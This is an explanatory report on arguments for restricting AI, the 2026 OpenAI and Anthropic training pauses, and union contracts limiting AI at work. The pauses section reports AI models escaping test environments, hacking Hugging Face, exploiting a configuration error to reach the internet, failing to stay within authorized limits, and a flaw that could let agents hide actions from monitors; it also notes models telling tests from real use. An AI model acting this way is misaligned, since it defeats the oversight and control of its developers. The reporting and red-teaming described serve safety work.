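# Jobs, copyright and safety as reasons to restrict advanced AI

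## The reasons for restricting AI and what each would restrict

Restrictions on artificial intelligence are the laws, contracts, court orders and voluntary promises that limit how companies build or use AI systems. Screenwriters, illustrators, AI researchers and families living near planned data centers have all asked for them, though these groups often have little else in common. Their reasons, according to *Anti-AI Explained* (Rumage, 2025), include lost jobs, copied work, human extinction and the water and electricity that data centers consume. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) distinguishes the fear of extinction from a much broader unease about automation and the environment that had been building for years.

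Many of these demands concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Making one takes several steps, and a rule can apply to one step without applying to the others.

### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, divides AI development into stages, the first three of which are training. Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples (text, pictures, audio) from across the internet. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up its network, whenever the network makes a mistake on an example. This runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding good outputs and penalizing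 bad ones, which takes less computing power and a great deal of human labor. Deployment begins when the developer connects the model to other software and puts it to use.

A company can deploy a model only to its own staff, in which case outsiders learn very little about it. It can also sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the model.

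AI development depends on three inputs: data, algorithms and compute (chips and computing power). Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that if a rule blocks one input, progress continues through the others, and that a shortage of data will lead to different AI than a shortage of chips. Restrictions also affect the stages of development differently. Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training as especially sensitive to policies on compute and data, while data labeling responds to labor costs and contracting rules. They also report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A cap on pre-training alone would therefore restrict less of AI development today than it would have in 2023.

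### The reasons at their strongest

The jobs argument for restricting AI does not depend on a forecast of mass unemployment. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* treats the matter as one of consent, arguing that talk of an AI race hides the fact that nobody asked ordinary people whether they wanted to enter it, with their jobs and data at stake. The terms of their employment also erode, even if nobody is dismissed, because workers have less bargaining power over pay and how the job gets done once a manager can credibly threaten to give their work to a machine. This can happen even if the machine does the work poorly. Simone Robutti, a tech-worker organizer in Berlin, told the Indian magazine Shaastra that software companies push AI into their workflows whatever the quality of the output, because investors are pouring money into automating cognitive work.

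The evidence on job numbers is weaker. Bengio and colleagues, working from research published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A New York Times report, carried by the Miami Herald in 2026, described a fall of about 150,000 in US tech jobs from 2022 through 2025, along with cuts of 10% at Meta. But *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, attributes recent layoffs partly to "AI washing", in which firms that overhired during the pandemic blame the technology. That seems a fair explanation for at least part of a decline that began in 2022. David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, goes further and calls the whole idea of AI destroying jobs a Luddite one, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026).

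None of this resolves the complaint about consent. A screenwriter who believes that total employment will hold up can still want a say in whether a studio replaces her. She objects to the use of AI in her workplace, and a contract could satisfy that objection.

The copyright complaint is about how developers trained the model, before anyone used it. They copied books, pictures and recordings without asking or paying, and now sell a product that competes with the people who made those works. This can be wrong even if the model isn't powerful. A common compromise is the opt-out, under which a developer may copy a work unless its owner objects. Ed Newton-Rex, who has run opt-out schemes for AI companies, thinks this is unfair. Several artists' organizations supported his 2024 statement against unlicensed training. The Art Newspaper (2024) reports him saying that most people miss the chance to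 opt out of even the best-run schemes, because they never hear of them or miss the email.

Creators usually want permission and pay rather than a ban. eWeek's *Paul McCartney Gives 400 Creatives' Voices Wings* (2025) describes an open letter in which more than 400 entertainment figures asked the US government to uphold existing copyright protections. One reader who replied to Barnett had never heard visual artists call for an absolute ban on copyrighted training data. According to this reader, artists wanted developers to ask first or to pay, as the music industry's more aggressive enforcement already pushed developers to do. Barnett objects that nearly free, personalized entertainment would be worth more than the income artists lose. That may be a reason to let the models compete with artists, but it is a poor reason not to pay them. The copyright argument applies to data collection and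 pre-training, and licensing the data would satisfy it.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Bensinger (2023) argues in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* that humanity is "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than people. He adds that researchers have little idea how to make such systems safe, and will have very little time to work it out between the first such system and the spread of the technology. If he is right, restrictions imposed only after visible harm would come too late, so they have to apply to training, before the dangerous model exists.

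Bengio and colleagues judged, on the evidence up to the end of 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities for a real loss of control. They also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. The main disagreement is over how much a model's good behavior should reassure people. In *Pause For Thought*, a review of an online debate about pausing AI, Alexander (2023) reports that the researcher Nora Belrose saw success in making language models behave as a sign that the work of controlling AI was going fairly well. Others replied that a model with quite different goals might behave just as nicely toward people who had power over it, and the debate did not settle the question.

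Even people who accept the danger disagree about when a restriction should end. According to Rumage, the protest group PauseAI wants a treaty that halts large-scale development until meaningful safety rules are in place. Another group, Stop AI, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, a theoretical AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, because it thinks no experiment could prove such a system safe.

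Another reason is that data centers use power and water, and people nearby worry about their bills and supply. The letter from DeepLearning.AI argues that data centers are very efficient for the work they do, and that hampering them would hurt the environment. Even if that is true for the country as a whole, it doesn't help a household whose bill has gone up. Restrictions made for this reason would apply to the data centers themselves. Michigan Public reported that New York moved closer to a pause on new data centers in June 2026.

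Concern about concentrated wealth and power can be a reason to oppose restrictions as well as to support them. According to Alexander, Quintin Pope considers the centralizing of power the biggest threat from AI. Pope would support rules that help small developers catch up with large ones and oppose rules that leave AI in the hands of a few supposedly safer corporations. Many people worried about catastrophe would welcome strict licensing of frontier models, but it might concentrate AI in this way.

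### Pausing and rolling back

A pause, or moratorium, halts an activity such as training or building until a set date or until some condition is met. In a rollback, a developer withdraws an existing model from service or deletes it. In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) set out what an international moratorium should include and assumed it was widely agreed that nobody would withdraw current systems. The debate that followed surprised him. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Manheim says he discovered a "non-trivial group" who wanted, for safety reasons, to roll AI back to before GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He had associated that wish with job displacement and copyright.

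A halt to future models does not help an illustrator whose clients have already left, so it is natural to associate such losses with a rollback of existing models. It is less clear that a rollback can work. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but if it has published the weights, an order to the company won't remove the copies other people hold. Deleting a model may also leave behind smaller models that developers trained on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

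A pause can also become a rollback if it is enacted late. Manheim urged every country to pass a law banning, from 2025, the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 that an international regulator had not reviewed. In 2023 that law would have stopped products nobody had yet built, but passing the same text now would require companies to withdraw existing models until the regulator had reviewed them.

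Pauses also differ in how they end. Alexander describes a simple pause of about six months, a "surgical" pause that developers save until just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause that lasts until a regulator is ready, and a total stop. He reports hardly any support for the simple pause, even among people who had signed a letter asking for it. Chips keep improving during a pause, so developers might make one large jump in capability when it ends, and the most careful companies would lose ground to any that ignored it.

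A milder option is to slow AI, which Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, takes to include both a general fall in the speed of progress and a shift of effort toward less risky work. She considers such restraint fairly ordinary, and cites the early recombinant DNA researchers who organized a moratorium on their own experiments and then worked under guidelines. *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that countries can slow AI with familiar regulation and without worldwide agreement, whereas a long-term moratorium would need cooperation on an unprecedented scale.

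### Four questions to ask of any restriction

It helps to ask the same things of every proposal:

- What does it restrict?
- Who decides?
- What would lift it?
- Does it reach models that already exist?

The best-known request for a pause is an open letter of March 2023. According to Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine that opposed it, the letter asked AI companies to agree to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

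The lifting condition, or what must be true for a restriction to end, is less clear. The letter asked for a pause of "at least 6 months", but it also said that powerful systems should go ahead only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Reason objected that this second condition amounts to demanding nearly perfect foresight. Unlike the six months, it might never be met. The letter did not restrict existing models, so GPT-4 and anything weaker could stay in service.

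### Three imagined models

Suppose a developer trains a model only on works it has licensed, and pays every rights holder in full. This office model can do most office work but is no use for designing weapons or for AI research. A second company trains a model on pirated books, but it is too weak to be useful to any employer. A third builds an extremely capable model from data it owns, and lets only its own researchers use it. No one loses a job to this in-house model, and the public may not know it exists.

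| Reason | Office model | Pirated-books model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Restricts its use at work | No objection: it replaces no one | No objection: no employer outside can use it |
| Copyright | No objection: everyone got paid | Restricts training, perhaps the model itself | No objection: the developer owns the data |
| Catastrophic risk | No objection, by assumption | No objection: far too weak | Restricts training and internal use |
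| Power and water | May restrict the data centers that run it | Hardly any effect | May restrict the data centers that train it |

No single reason in the table would restrict all three models, and the rules would also work quite differently in practice. A union could negotiate over when an employer may use the office model. Writers whose books were pirated would sue for damages, or conceivably for model destruction, a legal order to delete a trained model because of how the developer made it. Neither route would restrict the in-house model, nor would a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale. To restrict that model, someone outside the company would have to know about the training run, so proposals in this area tend to include reporting duties and chip tracking.

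These conclusions depend partly on the assumptions. Office work includes programming, and an office model that programmed well enough might worry people who fear catastrophe. Robutti's account also suggests that some manager would find a use for the feeble model. If the in-house developer had also used pirated books, authors would have a claim against it. But if the developer then paid them all and retrained the model, it would have the same capabilities and any danger that came with them. Similarly, a perfect proof of safety would not help the staff whom the office model replaces.

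The reasons can overlap, both in one person and in one measure. A halt on new data centers, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed in a federal bill, could please both a resident worried about electricity and a campaigner worried about extinction, though they might want it to end at different times. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes a London march in early 2026 where PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they had all reached the conclusion "slow down" from different concerns, including safety, labor and art.

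Artists often want AI restricted for both copyright and job reasons. Rumage describes creative professionals who object to developers using their work to train a technology meant to displace them, and mentions an open letter in which more than 200 musicians told technology companies to stop developing music generators that could devalue or replace human performers. Licensing addresses only the copyright objection, because a company that pays musicians to use their work can still build a lawful generator that takes their jobs.

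## Safety pauses announced by AI developers in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, each halted part of their AI training and gave safety as the only reason. Neither pause resulted from union bargaining or a court order. The pauses show what developers do and don't restrict when safety is the only concern.

### The employees' letter

In a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on new AI. The signers included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers later reached 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the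 letter, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the main concerns behind the letter was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signers did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Unlike the signers of the 2023 letter, they wanted only the option to "buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

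The signers had a reason for asking governments first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares a company's decision whether to slow down to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The tools the signers wanted would presumably have to include a way to check that competitors had slowed too.

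### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI slowed down AI training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Early evidence also suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

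OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of August 18, 2026. It had stopped reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The post does not mention any halt to pre-training, but this was still a real restriction, given how much post-training now contributes.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two-week pause, as did many workloads that did not yet meet its new security rules. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the safeguards. OpenAI first moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems, alignment being the work of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

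OpenAI required "more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest run, but it did not say how much would be enough or who outside the company would have to agree. It restarted the run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

The second pause began in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. RL training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers probably noticed little, because the pause applied to research systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the October 23 post that announced the restart, distinguishes these systems from the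 settings in which customers use released models.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI then patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. Closing escape routes is a fairly concrete condition for lifting a pause, since engineers can tell whether a particular route still works.

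Outsiders had less say in the decision to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

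OpenAI also withheld from the public a model it had already trained. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists its three proposals: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to extend the arrangement to authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

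Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him almost immediately, but the essay did not itself halt any training. Both companies kept releasing frontier models and said they meant to slow this work without stopping it, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November.

Amodei announced the actual delay in a second essay on November 30. Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the main purposes were to improve alignment and to better secure the model's weights, which a thief could otherwise copy and run without any of Anthropic's safeguards. He adds that no incident prompted the decision.

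Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models stay on sale. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects also continue, and Amodei concedes in a note to the essay that they will recover some of the lost time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, adds that Anthropic has suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If so, the suspension would affect customers before the training delay does.

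Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that make models more capable, and is moving over 100 more, as described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make the next generation more capable. This gives people time to study the model before they use it to build its successor.

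Pre-training will begin in January if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and later if it isn't. Anthropic makes that judgment itself. It can also drop the measures, which Amodei presents as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

He does not trust voluntary measures to be enough, and wants a federal law built on five principles:

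- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days.
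- Models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards could not go into training or deployment.

Amodei prefers this last rule to a cap on compute and would let a qualified agency set the levels. Such a law would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that every relevant country joined. His answer would be useful because the first reason would no longer apply if China stopped too, and he would have to rely on the other two.

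### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's leaders replied within hours. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

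OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure about the next word as someone choosing at random among ten equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and has promised to publish its own results over time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, so an industry-wide limit would first need a common test.

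The proposal did not stop any work. Altman and Brockman think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". UA.News points out that they do not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to get it.

### Do the pauses suit the companies, and are they long enough?

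Critics often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules of its industry to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this accusation in 2025. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let incumbents shut out newcomers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece, alleges that the outside auditors would come from organizations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

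The timing encouraged suspicion. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the essay came out, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers the charge of regulatory capture. That should reassure a video startup, though perhaps not a company trying to reach the frontier. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, replies that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI rules is public and the public is wary of the industry. The charge also fits the proposed law better than the delay, because Anthropic is giving up time while Google, according to Freedom Bunker, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

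Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the essay, but his objection is more damaging because it rests on what Anthropic has done. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

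Other critics think the measures are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". METR's recent review of Anthropic supports his concern. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can reliably tell which models will be dangerous, and fear that companies would get approval and carry on as before. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI until federal rules are in place.

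Amodei answers that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Both may be right about the competitive disadvantage, but that does not show that the pauses are long enough. OpenAI found and repaired serious security flaws in 11 days, so six weeks could plausibly be enough to make a model's weights much harder to steal. But a delay until January will not solve the deeper technical problem that worries Bensinger.

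### What the pauses leave out

Neither company makes jobs or copyright a condition of resuming. OpenAI's August post and its November statement mention neither subject. Anthropic's stated conditions are security and alignment, and none of Amodei's five principles covers employment or permission to use creative work. Anthropic is reviewing its pre-training data, as many artists would like, but Mynavi News reports that the purpose is to improve alignment, so the review could leave any pirated books in the data.

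As one of its security measures, Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own where it can, and Amodei wrote that Claude had sped up this work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading that day. If other companies also replace outside software, people who write and sell business software could lose work.

None of the pauses withdrew a model already on sale. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks earlier in the year, but it did so to comply with US export controls, as Fortune reported in July.

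Unions and creators' organizations have had little visible part in the response to Anthropic's delay. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet that might be expected to seek them out, quotes two legislators and four specialists in AI safety and policy. A fundraising appeal below its article accuses chatbots of stealing journalists' work, but the article does not connect that complaint with the delay. The delay would not settle it, because Anthropic does not have to pay anyone before it starts training the next model.

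## Union contracts that limit AI at work

Unions restrict AI mainly through collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates one contract for everyone it represents. The contract binds only the employers who sign it. Companies that make AI models rarely sign one, so its AI clauses cover how employers use the technology.

The best-known examples come from Hollywood. In 2023 screenwriters struck for 148 days and actors for 118, over pay from streaming as well as AI. Both bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services.

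### The 2023 Hollywood contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) worried that a studio could generate a script with a chatbot, then hire a writer to fix it and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The writer might also have to share the credit and some of the residuals that come with it, which are payments for later showings and sales.

The WGA's 2023 contract took away most of the reason for studios to give screenwriters AI drafts. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that, under the contract, AI does not count as a writer and its text does not count as literary material. A studio that gives a screenwriter an unpublished AI draft cannot use it to lower her pay or treat it as source material when deciding credits. She also keeps her separated rights, such as payment for sequels, which belong to the author of an original script.

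HR Dive reported that a studio cannot require a writer to use software such as ChatGPT, but a writer may use it if the company consents. These terms apply when a producer hires a WGA writer for a project, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. They make an AI draft a poor way to save money on a writer, but do not by themselves require anyone to hire a writer.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the studios left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI. According to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, the guild reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law already prohibited this.

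Actors had a different worry, that studios could reuse their faces and voices. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule requiring informed consent and compensation for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's voice or likeness. The rule covers living and dead performers, whether a studio makes the replica on set or builds it from existing material.

A synthetic performer is an invented character that looks like a human actor but isn't recognizable as any particular one. No individual has an obvious right to refuse its use, so the 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain before casting one. A producer who prompted an AI system with an actor's name and features also needed her consent if her eyes or mouth were recognizable in the result.

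### What changed in 2026

The writers' new contract runs until May 2030 and changes little on AI. It keeps all the 2023 protections and adds a rule about selling scripts to AI developers. Members approved it in April with 90.38% in favor, according to WGA (2026). The WGA describes its health fund as a key focus of the talks, and the companies agreed to add an estimated $280 million to it.

In the contract text that WGA (2026) published, that rule applies only when a studio is paid to license scripts to an unaffiliated company to train a commercial AI system that is open to the public. The studio must then notify the guild, which can ask for a meeting to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". The guild cannot veto the deal, and writers are not guaranteed a share of the money. The rule appears not to cover a studio that trains its own model on its own scripts.

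Actors obtained more, including a similar notice rule for licensed performances. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists twelve AI provisions, several of which close gaps in the 2023 terms. A producer can now build a replica of an actor from ordinary footage without scanning her, and the contract confirms that she has the same rights over that replica as over a scanned one.

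Producers may still alter a performance without new consent if it stays as "scripted, performed and/or recorded". But "scripted" now refers to a script the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene, so a producer cannot rewrite the scene later and rely on the new version. The 2023 contract left a larger gap for dubbing, because it let producers use an actor's replica to perform her role in another language without asking her. Productions that begin principal photography from July 2027 will need her consent.

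Another clause protects the union's ability to strike. During a strike, producers can no longer use a performer's replica where the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. A strike would cost a studio much less if it could continue production with replicas of the striking performers.

Synthetic performers had become a bigger issue since 2023, especially after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character, appeared in 2025. Producers now agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also agree that they do not intend to cast a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it adds "significant additional value". A producer must show this value compared with both an ordinary performance and a digital replica of a real actor.

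The union can take a violation of this promise about intentions to arbitration. It can seek damages beyond what a human actor would have earned, so breaking the rule could cost a studio more than it saved on salary. However, the parties did not define "significant additional value", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out. An arbitrator may have to decide whether a lower budget counts, and if it does, the clause will not protect many roles.

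### Ports, city offices and clinics

Dockworkers have gone further and restricted the machines themselves. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement, but it lets employers introduce semi-automated cranes if they meet agreed staffing levels. Much of this equipment does not depend on recent AI, but the union limits it for the same reason, to protect its members' jobs.

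City workers in Oakland, California, bargained over how AI would affect them. According to the Greek outlet Newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*, they feared dismissal, closer surveillance and mistaken judgments of their performance. They asked for a guarantee that nobody would lose a job or face discipline because of AI. They also wanted advance notice of new systems, information about how those systems worked and a right to bargain over their use.

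The union voted by 94.1% on October 22 to authorize a strike. More than 1,000 Oakland city workers were due to walk out for a day on November 5 (Russell, 2026, *More than 1,000 Oakland city workers could strike Nov. 5*). Before that date, the union and the city reached a tentative three-year agreement that requires the city to retrain or reassign people whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of dismissing them. It also raises pay by 2.5% in each of the first two years and 4% in the third. Members still had to ratify the agreement when *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026* (Yassin, 2026) described it.

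This agreement lets Oakland automate as much as it likes, provided it finds other work for the people affected. The dockworkers' rule is stronger because it bars port employers from installing fully automated cranes even if they offer every displaced worker another job. It also costs employers more as the machines improve. Dockworkers could probably insist on it because a port strike quickly holds up trade for the whole country.

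The Oakland clause has a weakness because somebody has to decide whether automation put a job at risk, and a city short of money could blame its budget instead. Another Oakland union, SEIU 1021, avoided this problem in its contract. Its *City of Oakland* says members, who had faced threats of layoffs during the talks, won wider redeployment rights in any future layoffs. On that description, a worker would not have to prove that software took her job.

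Mental health clinicians at Kaiser Permanente, a large US healthcare company, obtained a similar protection in November 2026. Their contract bars layoffs until late 2029, according to HeadTopics' *Kaiser mental health clinicians in California ratify labor contract*. Kaiser must also give notice and hear advice from a union-appointed group of clinicians before it changes how it provides care, including through AI. If Kaiser goes ahead anyway, the union can bargain over the effects.

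Kaiser largely rejected wording that AI could support therapists but not replace them. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker who took part in the talks, said the clinicians had "bought ourselves some time" for legislators to act. The ban on layoffs works rather like a pause, since it expires on a set date regardless of the safety or quality of AI therapy.

San José, also in California, agreed with its two largest unions not to hire, fire, promote or discipline anyone based on AI software alone, according to *聖荷西市公務員工會 暫緩罷工危機* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. In September 2026 California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work in October 2025.

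A law can cover people who have no union, which matters in a country where only about 10% of employees, and about 6% of those in private companies, belong to one. But a rule about who makes the decision does not protect a job that the employer no longer needs. A human manager can still accept the software's recommendation to dismiss a worker, or abolish the post because an AI system now does the work.

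### Has AI reduced employment?

The evidence that AI has already cost many people their jobs is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found the best-known signs of harm to jobs in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of American workers, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in those exposed occupations had held steady or grown.

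The researchers accounted for shocks that hit a whole company, so general cutbacks at technology firms cannot easily explain the gap. But payroll records do not show whether an employer used AI, and higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may have hurt junior programmers more than senior ones in the same firm. The 13% is also a relative figure, so it does not measure how many jobs were lost or whether the young people found work elsewhere.

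If the Stanford researchers are right, the contracts may be protecting the wrong people. A ban on layoffs does not help young people who are never hired. It could even make it harder for them to find work, since an employer that cannot lay off current staff may save money by leaving vacancies unfilled.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts in 2025 to AI. The AI figure depends on what employers choose to say. They can inflate it by blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons, known as "AI washing", while some companies may not mention AI, to avoid a fight with their staff. The count also excludes vacancies that employers stop filling without an announcement.

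Goldman Sachs's AI Adoption Tracker uses a Census Bureau survey to follow the share of US companies that use AI, and also tracks signs of AI's effect on the labor market. Adoption rates can indicate where job losses might appear, but a company can count as a user whether it has replaced a department or lets a few people draft emails with a chatbot. In an Ernst & Young survey from the summer of 2026, cited by Newmoney, nearly seven in ten state and local agencies had adopted generative AI tools or were introducing them. That explains why city unions are bargaining over AI, but it is little help in estimating how many jobs AI will replace.

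Other researchers have found hardly any effect. Martha Gimbel and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the US had changed since ChatGPT appeared. The mix had changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and part of the shift began before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against an economy-wide upheaval but weaker evidence against the Stanford result, because the mix of occupations can look much the same while companies replace junior staff with fewer, more senior people.

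In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Chatbots had made almost no difference to individual workers' earnings or hours by the end of 2024, even where employers encouraged their use. But Denmark has strong unions and its own labor rules, and the study covers chatbots rather than the AI agents that companies have adopted since.

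The effect of AI is particularly hard to isolate in Hollywood. The WGA blames the loss of writing jobs on a contraction of the industry, which would have hurt writers even without AI.

The case for a retraining clause does not depend on how many people AI will replace. The clause costs an employer little if AI replaces few people and matters a great deal if it replaces many. The same argument does not support a ban on machines, because a ban can be expensive even when nobody would have lost a job.

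### Who receives the gains from automation

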